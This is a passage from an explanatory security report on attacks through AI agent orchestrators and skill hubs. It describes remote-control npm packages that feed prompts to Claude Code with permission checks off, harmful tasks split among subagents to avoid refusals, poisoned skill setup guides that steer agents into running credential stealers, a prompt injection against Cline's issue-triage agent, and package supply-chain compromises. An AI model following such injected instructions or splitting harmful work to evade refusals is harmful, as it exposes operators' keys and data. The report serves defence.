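A refusal can still stop the harm if the subagent that refuses has a permission no other agent has. In the mixed OMNI-LEAK tests, GPT-4.1 mini was an easily fooled orchestrator, but when the subagents used Claude Sonnet 4, the system leaked data at most once in 84 questions, and usually not at all. Only the database agent could read the private table, so no other agent could take over when it refused. The database agent could also see the attacker's full instruction. A malicious orchestrator would have no reason to show it that instruction, and a subagent has little reason to refuse an ordinary-looking request for the same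 records.

### From hijacked systems to malicious packages

None of these four studies tested an orchestrator that was malicious from the start. Three start with an honest system and either compromise it through something it reads or assume it has already been compromised that way. In the fourth, Mao and colleagues gave one subagent a harmful goal but left the orchestrator honest.

The findings about how these systems work still apply, because the system's design gives an orchestrator control over tasks and reports however it became malicious. Subagents still inherit broad access, and the operator still sees mostly summaries. An attacker who controls the orchestrator from the start also skips the hardest part of these attacks. In OMNI-LEAK, the injected text had to mislead the database agent and then the orchestrator, and most failed attacks presumably failed at one of those steps.

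The success rates don't carry over to malicious orchestrators. They may be too low for an orchestrator program, which doesn't have to be persuaded. A text-only orchestrator first has to get the operator's main agent to follow it, and the SkillHarm tests showed that models differ greatly in how readily they obey a malicious skill. The main agent would then also have to hide the purpose from its subagents, and a model that understood the purpose well enough to hide it might be more likely to refuse.

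Two other findings come closer to the case of a malicious publisher. Naik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that an adversary can get a harmful result by splitting a harmful task among models that are each safe alone. The adversary picks and combines the models, as an orchestrator's publisher can. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Lupinacci and others in which models that resisted a prompt injection always complied when the same request came from another agent. An orchestrator is another agent, and a subagent has even more reason to obey it than an equal.

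Neither finding shows how often current subagents would comply with requests like the invoice example. A researcher could test this by giving one agent a complete harmful job, giving the same job in pieces to several subagents, and comparing how often they refuse. It is also unknown whether operators would notice. Claude Code's auto mode reviews each subagent's actions and final report, which may catch an email to an unfamiliar address. However, the four studies did not test auto mode against a plan whose individual steps all look acceptable.

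## Published orchestrators that give a remote party control of the operator's agents

Most orchestrators include their publisher's instructions in the package, but some npm packages instead connect the operator's machine to a server whose address the publisher hardcoded. They pass each message from the server to the operator's coding agent as a task. Whoever runs the server can give the agent new work at any time, and reading the package beforehand doesn't reveal what that work will be.

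In 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation's database listed several of these packages as malicious, mostly because of analyses by Amazon Inspector. The analyses describe what the code can do, but none reports a victim or a harmful command that a publisher sent. Some of the packages could plausibly be legitimate products, because people do want to control a coding agent from their phone or another computer.

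### agenthub-multiagent-mcp

OSV's *MAL-2026-13399* (2026) covers version 1.57.0 of agenthub-multiagent-mcp. The package includes a worker, a program that keeps running in the background and handles tasks in four steps:

1. It connects to the publisher's server over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send messages at any time.
2. When the server sends a "dispatch" message, the worker saves the message's text as a prompt.
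3. It starts Claude Code in non-interactive mode with that prompt, in a project folder that the operator has configured.
4. Claude Code works on the task with its file tools, its shell and any MCP tools, with permission checks switched off.

The launch command limits how many turns the agent may take, but the server can send another task. The agent isn't confined to the project folder, because its shell commands can reach anything the operator's account can. The worker doesn't need code for stealing keys, since the server can ask the agent to find and upload them. Claude might refuse a request worded that openly, but the server can reword it and try again in a new session, as an orchestrator can with its subagents.

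The package's setup wizard configures the worker to start at every login. On Windows it adds a script to the Startup folder that runs a hidden launcher. On macOS it creates the launch agent `com.agenthub.worker`, and on Linux the user service `agenthub-worker`. Both systems also restart the worker if it stops. As with planted configuration, an operator who uninstalls the package has to remove these entries separately.

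The package also misstates where it comes from. Its metadata and the download instructions in its README both point to a repository called "agenthub" under Anthropic's GitHub account. The listed author is "Krishi AI", and the server has no visible connection to Anthropic. An operator could reasonably have concluded from the link that Anthropic made the tool for its own harness. The link doesn't prove an intention to deceive, because a coding agent might have written the metadata and invented the address.

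### Four similar packages

Four more packages work roughly the same way: @agenthub-ai/agent (OSV's *MAL-2026-12312* (2026)), claude-remote-agent (OSV's *MAL-2026-13376* (2026)), @guangnao/claude-cli (OffSeq's *@guangnao/claude-cli (npm) · Malicious Code* (2026)) and claw-subagent-service (OSV's *MAL-2026-3757* (2026)). Despite the similar name, @agenthub-ai/agent uses a different server from agenthub-multiagent-mcp, and neither record links the two.

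| | @agenthub-ai/agent | claude-remote-agent | @guangnao/claude-cli | claw-subagent-service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the remote party can do | Send prompts to Claude Code; read, write and search files directly | Type into a Claude Code terminal; send single prompts; fetch stored conversations | Send jobs that run on the operator's Claude subscription | Send prompts to the local agent; run start, stop and restart scripts |
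| Permission checks | Off | No change reported, but the remote party can answer the prompts | Not reported | Not reported |
| When it starts | When the operator starts it, and at every login once its install command has run | When the operator starts it | When the operator starts it | On Windows, during installation, and automatically from then on |
| What the operator is told | The server matches the advertised purpose | Not reported | The README calls the remote hub optional, but the program joins it by default | The README documents the purpose, but the installation asks nothing |
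| Updates | The server can trigger one | Not reported | Not reported | Checks npm every six hours and installs the newest version on Windows and macOS |

Permission prompts in claude-remote-agent offer little protection even if they stay on, because the remote party sees the same terminal as a person at the machine and can approve its own requests. The package also sends the remote party stored Claude Code conversations on request, including the operator's prompts and the commands the agent ran. A remote client might need these to display earlier chats, but they could contain passwords or confidential code.

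The evidence of deception is strongest for @guangnao/claude-cli. Its code uses a custom decoder only to hide the address of the publisher's hub. A developer has no obvious innocent reason to hide an address the program must contact anyway. The remote jobs use up the operator's paid Claude usage, so the publisher could use other people's subscriptions or sell access to them. OffSeq also warns that the jobs could run commands on the machine if Claude's tools are available to them. In OffSeq's description, the program uses the operator's key locally and returns only the answer, so the key doesn't appear to leave the machine.

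The most intrusive of the four is claw-subagent-service. On Windows it runs under LocalSystem, an account with more privileges than an ordinary user. Every 30 seconds it sends its vendor the contents of OpenClaw sessions, lists of projects and tasks, and the computer's MAC address. Amazon Inspector first reported a version on 14 May and reported version 1.4.0 on 5 August, so the publisher apparently kept releasing versions after the first report. Installations with the automatic update would have fetched them without any action by the operator.

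### When the product does what it promised

According to the analysis of @agenthub-ai/agent, the server belongs to the advertised product, which connects a coding agent to a paired phone app, and the program runs only when the operator starts it. Both points favour the publisher. Amazon Inspector objects that anyone who controls the server, breaks into it or intercepts the connection gets full control of every connected machine. This is a serious weakness, but most remote control services have some version of it.

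Two days later, Amazon Inspector also reported agenthub-ai, a package that uses the same server. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-13615* (2026), its README states that the agent runs without permission checks by default and documents the remote update. The package also replaces parts of Anthropic's software kit with an empty package from another publisher, and Amazon Inspector warns that this publisher could add malicious code later. This seems unlikely, because the replacement names an exact version and npm does not let publishers reuse a version number.

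The record for @agenthub-ai/agent also includes a much harsher warning from GitHub, which advises treating any computer with the package as "fully compromised" and replacing every key stored on it. GitHub attached the same warning to @rafaelsene01/agent-flow, a program that coordinates Claude Code work on GitHub projects. OSV's record for that package, *MAL-2026-6111* (2026), also includes an Amazon Inspector analysis that found nothing to justify the warning.

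The publisher of agent-flow scrambled its code to make it hard to read. Amazon Inspector unscrambled the code and found that it matched the package's description. It ran a server that only the operator's machine could reach, used the operator's GitHub token to contact GitHub, and started Claude Code. It didn't read stored secrets, fetch code from elsewhere or send data to anyone but GitHub. The analysis concludes that the scrambling makes review harder but is not an attack, and recommends that a person check the package. The database still lists all 17 known versions as malicious. GitHub's entry gives no reason, so the listing may be based on something in another version.

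The GitHub paragraph is evidently standard text, so it is weak evidence about the particular package. Following its advice may still make sense for an operator who ran @agenthub-ai/agent, because somebody else could have read their files, whatever the publisher intended.

Skill hubs have the same difficulty with ordinary orchestrators. The hub skills.sh shows audits from several security companies, and on 10 May 2026 three of them examined the same skill for running the orchestrator claude-flow:

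- Socket's *Claude Flow CLI* (2026) gave a warning. It found that the skill's broad powers generally fit its purpose and that the risk was "not confirmed malware".
- Snyk's *Claude Flow CLI* (2026) also gave a warning and rated the risk as medium.
- Gen Agent Trust Hub's *Claude Flow CLI* (2026) failed the skill and rated the risk as high, with data exfiltration and prompt injection among its labels.

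All three objected that the skill tells the agent to download and run the newest version of claude-flow each time, so claude-flow's publisher can change what runs on the machine without changing the skill. In April, Socket's *Hooks Automation* (2026) put a "Malware" alert on a skill from claude-flow's own repository, although the text underneath said that the main concern was "not obvious malware" but that the skill made many events in Claude Code trigger commands automatically. An orchestrator has to start programs and direct agents, so an audit that judges orchestrators by what they can do will flag honest and malicious ones alike.

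### Tests for telling a product from malware

Since the powers are the same, the difference has to lie in how the publisher obtains and uses them. These cases suggest five tests:

1. Disclosure: does the documentation explain that someone else can send tasks, and what data leaves the machine? The README for agenthub-ai explains its most dangerous setting. The one for @guangnao/claude-cli gives a false account of how the program joins the hub.
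2. Consent: does the operator have to switch on the remote connection? Installing a package isn't enough, because an operator may not know what the installation starts. claw-subagent-service fails here in spite of its documentation. @agenthub-ai/agent passes, though one command from the operator then makes the connection return at every login.
3. True provenance: do the named author, the repository and the server belong together? In agenthub-multiagent-mcp they do not.
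4. Control of the server: can the operator choose the server, or at least stop its owner from writing tasks? A phone app could sign each message with a key that only the operator's devices hold, and the program could reject everything else. Amazon Inspector doesn't report such a safeguard in any of the six packages above that accept remote tasks.
5. Permission checks: does the agent still ask the operator before risky actions? The person who answers must be the operator, which claude-remote-agent cannot guarantee.

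Disclosure, consent and provenance are evidence of a publisher's honesty, since an honest publisher has little reason to mislead people about them. Control of the server and permission checks are better evidence of how much damage a dishonest publisher, or someone who stole the publisher's password, could do. An honest package can therefore still be too dangerous to run on a machine with valuable files. The agenthub-ai packages are probably in this group, while @guangnao/claude-cli looks like malware even without a known victim. claude-remote-agent is harder to classify because its record doesn't include what users were told.

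The three honesty tests are better at detecting deception than at proving good faith, because an attacker could pass all of them by publishing a well-documented product and then abusing it later.

### The allegation against claude-flow

The claude-flow dispute is harder than these cases because the package is popular and its source code is public. The package coordinates groups of agents for Claude Code, and its maintainer publishes as rUv. The project became Ruflo in February 2026. AlphaSignal's *How Ruflo Turns Claude Code Into a Multi-Agent Platform* reports roughly 52,000 weekly npm downloads under the two names combined.

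On 22 January 2026, Chenoweth and Chenoweth (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, alleged that claude-flow contained a hidden backdoor. They described a feature that fetched "patterns" from a list stored on IPFS, a network that stores files under addresses calculated from their contents. These patterns could influence how Claude divided and coordinated work. The program found the list through IPNS, a naming system that lets the holder of a private key change which file a name leads to. According to the disclosure, claude-flow's author could therefore send new behaviour to every installation at any time.

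A digital signature should have shown that the list came from the right publisher. The code that the Chenoweths reproduce checked only that the signature was 64 characters long, so any text of that length would pass. If this check failed, the program printed a warning and continued. They add that hooks in the project's settings ran claude-flow automatically on many Claude Code events and could trigger the download without the user asking.

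The Chenoweths give file names and approximate line numbers for the signature check, so others can examine it. Their claim that rUv designed it to deceive reviewers has much less support, because someone trying to do that would probably not have explained the check's limits in the code. A comment directly above the check reads "For demo: Check signature length", and another says that real verification belongs in the production version.

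Other details suggest an unfinished feature. The registry's "public key" is a readable label that could not verify anything. Its IPNS name ends in letters in alphabetical order alternating with digits, so it looks made up. If it is, nobody holds the matching private key, so not even the author could have published patterns there. The program would instead have used its built-in list, which the operator had already installed. The disclosure presents that list as a guaranteed way to attack users but gives no example of harmful content in it.

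The commit that introduced the code lists Claude Opus 4.5 as co-author, and coding agents often leave placeholders of this kind. The project has admitted to others. AlphaSignal describes a May 2026 self-audit in which the project counted about 195 of roughly 240 tools as working code, while parts including agent execution were still placeholders.

The Chenoweths also overstate some of their evidence. Their summary says that claude-flow contacts IPFS on every operation, but their detailed section says only that the hooks can trigger this. They claim that users see no warnings, though the code they quote prints two. One version of the disclosure ends with a request for sponsorship, which gives them some interest in an alarming story but doesn't discredit the code they quote.

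It is unclear whether rUv has answered the allegation. The Chenoweths wrote the disclosure the day they found the code, and their timeline lists notifying the author as still to be decided. Another copy of the disclosure leaves out the sponsorship request but has the same gap in its timeline.

The project has since added real signatures elsewhere. Ruflo's *RVFA Ed25519 Code Signing* module signs and verifies "appliance" files with Ed25519, a standard signature method, but this doesn't show that anyone repaired the check on downloaded patterns. *Agentic Validation System* (ruvnet, May 2026) describes a signed list of the project's bug fixes that lets users confirm each fix is still in the code. The page doesn't mention the January allegation.

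That signature also can't show that rUv made the list. The software calculates the signing key from the identifier of a public commit, so that anyone can work out the matching public key. Anyone can work out the private key in the same way and sign an altered list with it. The signature can still reveal accidental changes.

The five tests give a mixed result:

- Disclosure was poor, if the Chenoweths are right that no changelog entry explained the IPFS feature.
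- Consent was weak, because hooks could start the download automatically.
- The provenance is true as far as the evidence goes. The author is named and the code sits in the repository that the package claims.
- The publisher keeps control after installation. The hooks quoted in the disclosure run the newest test version of claude-flow, so a new release can change what happens on the operator's machine.
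- The Chenoweths don't allege that claude-flow switched off permission checks, although the hooks themselves run without asking.

The evidence shows that claude-flow's operators depended heavily on one publisher, but it doesn't establish that the package was malware. Socket's *claude-flow* lists a single maintainer and 660 versions, and rUv describes releasing test versions daily. On 8 May 2026 the project shipped faults that printed an error whenever Claude edited a file and broke installation on a new version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. As ruvnet points out, such a fault reaches every user immediately. A malicious release from a stolen account could reach users the same way, without IPFS.

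### The Ruflo vulnerability

In July 2026 the project disclosed a serious flaw in a different part of the software. Some organisations host Ruflo themselves using Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Ruflo's default Docker setup included an *MCP bridge*, a program that receives and carries out the agents' tool calls. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, the bridge offered 233 tools, including a shell, and accepted requests without a password from anyone who could reach it over the network.

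An attacker could run a command inside the container with a single request, then read the operator's keys for AI services, start groups of agents at the operator's expense, and insert harmful patterns into the store the agents learn from. Noma Labs, which named the flaw RufRoot, warned that these patterns could alter the output for all users of the installation. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Ruflo fixed it in version 3.16.3.

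An attacker using RufRoot could have influenced the agents much as the Chenoweths feared rUv would, but the flaw isn't evidence for their allegation, because it let anyone in and gave the publisher no special access. Forgetting to require a password is also a common mistake in software that developers first run on their own machines. The maintainers confirmed the problem, fixed it and published instructions for affected users.

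The project has also relayed a fix for a separate flaw in agentic-flow, a related package run by the hooks in the January disclosure. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-VCV2-R9JH-99M5*, attackers could inject shell commands into inputs that agentic-flow handled. Version 2.0.14 fixed the flaw, and the developers added a test that fails if anyone reintroduces the unsafe code without a documented exemption.

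The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of RufRoot when MITRE published the record on 9 July. Installing version 3.16.3 stops strangers from accessing the bridge, but it doesn't invalidate keys that someone has already copied. Operators whose bridge was reachable should replace those keys and check the pattern store, because a poisoned pattern could survive the update.

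## How a package turns malicious after it has been approved

An operator who reads a skill before installing it, or relies on a hub's scan, approves one version at one moment. The package can change afterwards in three ways. Its publisher can update it, somebody can rewrite a web page that it sends agents to, or an attacker can take over an honest publisher's account and release a malicious version. Operators and registries have four main defences:

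- *Pinning* tells the installer to use one exact version until the operator chooses another.
- A *checksum*, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the file differs from the one the operator approved, the codes don't match and the installer rejects it.
- A *waiting period*, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days, which gives others time to find malware.
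- *Rescanning* repeats the security check after the package changes.

Pinning and checksums keep a package as it was, so they help only if the approved version was clean.

### The Paperclip clones on skills.sh

In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and added credential theft only after the copies had begun to collect installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign:

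1. On 2 July a GitHub account created an organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the project's source code into it.
2. On 5 July skills.sh showed the first installs. The skill files were still exact copies of the originals.
3. On 11 July the attacker put the same new setup guide in seven places in the repository. It told agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. That day the leading skill was eighth on the hub's trending list.
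4. On 30 July the attacker added an install script to the copied Paperclip program, which could then start the theft without an agent reading anything.
5. Late on 1 August Zenity noticed the skills. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. Several skills referred to a setup guide, which agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide called the attacker's copy the only supported version and warned agents not to use the real npm package. On Mac and Linux, the stealer searched 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, the settings of AI coding tools and other secrets.

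By 2 August the counters for this family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. The hub counts each skill separately, so this total is not the number of users. Several of the skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so one operator who installed the whole family may have added about six to the total. An installed copy did nothing until an agent followed the guide or somebody ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

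The same attacker published two PyPI packages containing versions of the stealer. Researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. PyPI works with outside researchers who regularly scan its packages, which may explain part of the difference.

Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names apparently reserved for later use, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Removing a skill from the hub doesn't delete the copies already on operators' machines, so operators have to delete those themselves.

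### Rescans, shared names and bulk updates

Orca Security investigated a prominent skill marketplace that it doesn't name, though its description fits skills.sh. The marketplace scanned a skill when it first listed it and again when its install count passed a threshold. If the publisher changed the skill between those scans, the skill's page still showed the old, clean result.

Orca also found that installing a new skill silently replaced any installed skill of the same name, even one from a different publisher, and that the update command refreshed every installed skill at once, with no way to pin one or review the changes first. An operator who wanted a fix for one skill had to accept the changes to all the others.

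To test these weaknesses, Orca's researchers published skills that reported back the address and name of each computer that ran them. People on several networks installed the skills, and their agents ran the code. One skill had the agent install a second, which replaced a widely used skill made by the marketplace's operator. Orca doesn't say how many computers the skills reached.

Pinning would have protected operators who installed the Paperclip clones before 11 July. The skills command copies a folder, so even without a pin their copies stayed clean until they ran an update. Anyone who first installed the skills after that date would have pinned the malicious version.

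Checksums would have revealed that files changed on 11 July, but honest publishers change their files too, so somebody has to read each change before accepting it. Reviewing changes is the main burden of both measures, and an operator who skips it will also miss genuine fixes. Orca recommends locking skills to a specific commit where the tools allow it.

A waiting period of three days or even two weeks would not have stopped the malicious skills, because nobody reported them for three weeks. A hub would also have to count the waiting period from the latest change, since the skills already had six days of history when they turned malicious.

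Rescanning after every change would have given the hub a chance to catch the new guide, whose harmful command was written out in full. The work would fall mainly on the hub, which would have to recheck a catalogue of almost a million skills as they change. It is unclear how well the scanners would have done, since the clones became popular enough that they may well have been scanned again.

### Instructions that stay on the publisher's website

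None of these measures covers content outside the package, such as the patterns that claude-flow could download or the product list used by money-radar. In June 2026, AIR, the company that later reported TrojanPony, publicly demonstrated this problem.

AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage, which promised to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool. The skill contained no harmful command, but it sent the agent to a web address AIR controlled for setup instructions. At first the address led to the genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

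AIR reported reaching about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and said it could have taken full control of all of them. The Hacker News (2026) points out that these claims come only from AIR. In the same post, AIR advertised a managed skill marketplace it was launching.

Other parts of the account can be checked. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the traces on GitHub, including the request to add the skill to a popular marketplace repository and its review. The skill was still in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. Hoppe found that the skill's instructions were what a competent author would write for a new and changing tool, except that the address they gave didn't belong to Google. The Hacker News adds that the scanners AIR named check only the submitted package, and that Trail of Bits had independently shown the limits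 of such scans three weeks earlier.

Pinning and checksums would not have stopped the attack, because the skill was identical before and after it. A waiting period would have failed too, since AIR could choose when to change the outside page. Rescanning the folder would have found the same harmless text. A scanner that followed the links would see only what the page contained at that moment, so it would have to keep checking for as long as anyone used the skill.

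An operator can control outside content by saving a reviewed copy of the page with the skill and pointing the agent to it. The copy then becomes outdated, which is a real drawback for a tool that changes often. Refusing every skill with an outside link would be simpler, but it would exclude many honest skills because authors have good reasons to link to current documentation. The Paperclip attacker also used outside content. The setup guide fetched the stealer from a server each time, so even a pinned copy of the guide didn't control which program would run.

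### LiteLLM: a security scanner exposes the publishing keys

Waiting periods work much better when an attacker takes over a package that many people already use. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to PyPI. Researchers attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The malware stole SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, tried to spread to connected servers, and installed a backdoor.

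The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three contributing factors in *Security Townhall Updates*. The build used an unpinned version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. The compromised Trivy could therefore read the credentials and send them out.

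According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, reading LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious code, because only the PyPI files contained it. The project's discussion page was also unreliable. The owner's account closed the public warning as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

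PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the registry blocked the malicious versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes. During that time, people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of only about 40 minutes, but it tells everyone who upgraded over a period of more than five hours to check their systems. PyPI's account is probably better because PyPI runs the registry and breaks its figure into stages.

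PyPI used the malicious downloads to estimate what share of installs pin LiteLLM. The library normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, about 1,700 a minute or roughly 260,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are about 46% of that, so PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs fetch whatever version is newest. The estimate assumes that downloads ran at their usual rate that day. It also counts installs, many of which can come from one automated build system.

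LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies and was not affected by the attack. Agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools install LiteLLM as a dependency, so operators who had never heard of it could still receive it. Pinning only the orchestrator would not have protected these operators, who needed a lockfile that also fixed the versions of its indirect dependencies.

According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a seven-day delay would have stopped the malicious versions, but checksums alone would not have, because the versions were real PyPI uploads with valid checksums. Checksums help against a different attack. A PyPI release can contain several files for different systems, so an attacker with a stolen account could add a poisoned file to an old release that operators had pinned by version number. A checksum would reject the new file. PyPI has also restricted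 this attack by rejecting new files after 14 days, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). As a result, maintainers who want an old release to support a new version of Python have to publish a new release.

### Cline: an unwanted second agent

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package had a new install script that installed OpenClaw on the operator's machine.

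The weakness behind the theft was an agent that Cline used to handle incoming reports on GitHub. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains that Cline had Claude sort the reports and let it run shell commands. Anyone could write a report whose title contained a prompt injection, and from there reach the process that held Cline's publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong npm token. A management page showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the token.

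Version 2.3.0 remained current for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and the official advisory rates the severity low. But operators had a second agent program on their machines that they had not chosen and might never update. SafeDep notes that the same script could have installed a password stealer.

Pinning the earlier version or waiting one day would have avoided the release. A repeat scan after installation would have been too late to stop the script, but it could have shown operators that they needed to remove OpenClaw. Cline now publishes without long-lived tokens and attaches provenance records to its releases.

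### The August worm and valid provenance

Provenance records, which are signed records of a package's origin, did not stop the largest attack of the summer. On 4 August an attacker used the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data storage library with over 600 million npm downloads a month, to push malicious code to its repository. According to Cycode, it isn't known how the attacker got into the account. Thirty-three minutes after the push, a poisoned version was on npm. It carried a valid provenance record because the attacker had used the project's own release process, as OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) explains. In the LiteLLM attack, the source was clean and the attackers uploaded directly, so a missing record could have raised suspicion.

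The malware was a new member of the Shai-Hulud family, whose earlier waves in 2026 included Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), an install script collected credentials, including those for Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. If the malware found an npm token that could publish without a second login step, it downloaded the owner's other packages, added itself to them and published new versions. The packages it reached included @or-sdk/agents, a developer kit for agents, which had three poisoned versions (OSV's *MAL-2026-11668* (2026)).

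SafeDep verified 353 poisoned versions of 79 packages in the Keyv-linked npm attack, while the security company Aikido reported 1,381 versions of 868 packages. When The Hacker News published *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), there was no complete public list to check Aikido's total against. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the number of versions at over 1,300.

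Lockfiles would have kept existing projects on clean versions, and a waiting period would have covered the hours in which the worm spread. npm 12 blocked the install script by default. But the worm, like its predecessors, also planted startup hooks in repositories, which can run without a package install. Cycode advises victims to remove the malware's hooks and its destructive trigger before they revoke stolen credentials, because revoking the credentials sets off the trigger.

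### How long to wait

On 17 November attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official product for building agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the second appeared after PyPI had blocked the first, so the attackers still had access. Like LiteLLM's attackers, they used a `.pth` startup file, and the framework continued to work normally. The credential stealer also requested new access tokens from cloud services. Replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel tokens that a service has already issued, so victims also have to review the access those tokens grant.

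One hijacked version of Microsoft's Agent Framework package on PyPI was available for 31 minutes and the other for about eight, with an estimated 150 downloads (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Microsoft had not explained the takeover by 22 November (KBY Technologies, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*).

Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious agent-framework, LiteLLM and Cline versions. The Python installer uv already supported such waits, and in April pip added a setting to wait a fixed number of days (Larson (2026), in *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns*). GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, now waits three days by default. GitHub argues that this covers the period in which most such attacks operate without delaying updates longer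 than necessary, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*.

The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that security fixes arrive late. An operator who pinned a version of Ruflo older than 3.16.3 stayed exposed to the RufRoot flaw. A three-day wait would have given attackers three more days to exploit it after the project disclosed it. Dependabot therefore skips the wait for security updates. PyPI recommends combining waits with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Operators can also override the delay for a single installation, but somebody still has to notice that the fix is urgent.

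Waiting also depends on others examining the release first. If nobody did, a three-day wait would only delay the attacks by three days. Automated monitoring reduces this problem. Elastic says it caught the agent-framework compromise six minutes after publication. Malware that delays its activity is harder to catch by watching its behavior. SANDWORM_MODE held back most of its activity for up to four days, longer than a three-day wait.

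## How many skills are malicious, and how well scanners find them

Waiting periods and rescans only work if somebody recognises the malicious package in time. On skill hubs, this job falls mainly to automated scanners. Published shares of malicious or suspicious skills range from 0.16% to 46.8%, mostly because they measure different things.

### The published counts

Koi's early audit of ClawHub found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, nearly all of them part of the ClawHavoc campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). That same week, Snyk researchers reported on 3,984 ClawHub skills in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026). They confirmed 76 as malicious by hand, and their scanner found security flaws in 1,467.

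Broader searches found far smaller shares. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, collected 150,108 skills from seven hubs. Their scanner flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those as malicious. The security company ESET found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

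Other figures are counts of warnings. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected the verdicts that three hubs displayed in March 2026. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did the same for ClawHub later that year.

Two recent reports give no rate comparable with these. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that Acronis identified, which carried trojans, infostealers and cryptocurrency miners, but it does not give the total number of skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills, which are not a random sample of the skills operators can install.

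| Count by | Date | Where | Skills examined | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | December 2025 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 31,132 | 8,126 (26.1%) vulnerable | Automated scan |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) malicious | Sandbox runs, then two reviewers |
| Koi | February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) malicious | Audit with an agent's help |
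| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) malicious | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) with flaws | Automated scan |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub; skills.sh; SkillsDirectory | Skills with a published verdict | 46.8%; 23%; 6% suspicious | The hubs' own scanners |
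| Wang and colleagues | About March 2026 | Seven hubs | 150,108 | 400 (0.27%) malicious | Automated scan, then reviewers |
| ESET | May 2026 | Public repositories | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) malicious | Automated verdicts |
| VirusTotal | October 2026 | Submissions | 35,878 | No comparable rate | Analysis of submitted skills |
| Acronis | November 2026 | OpenClaw skills | No total | More than 575 malicious | Researchers' identification |
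| Yang and colleagues | November 2026 | ClawHub | 84,560 | 45.8% "do not install" | One of the hub's scanners |

### Why the rates differ

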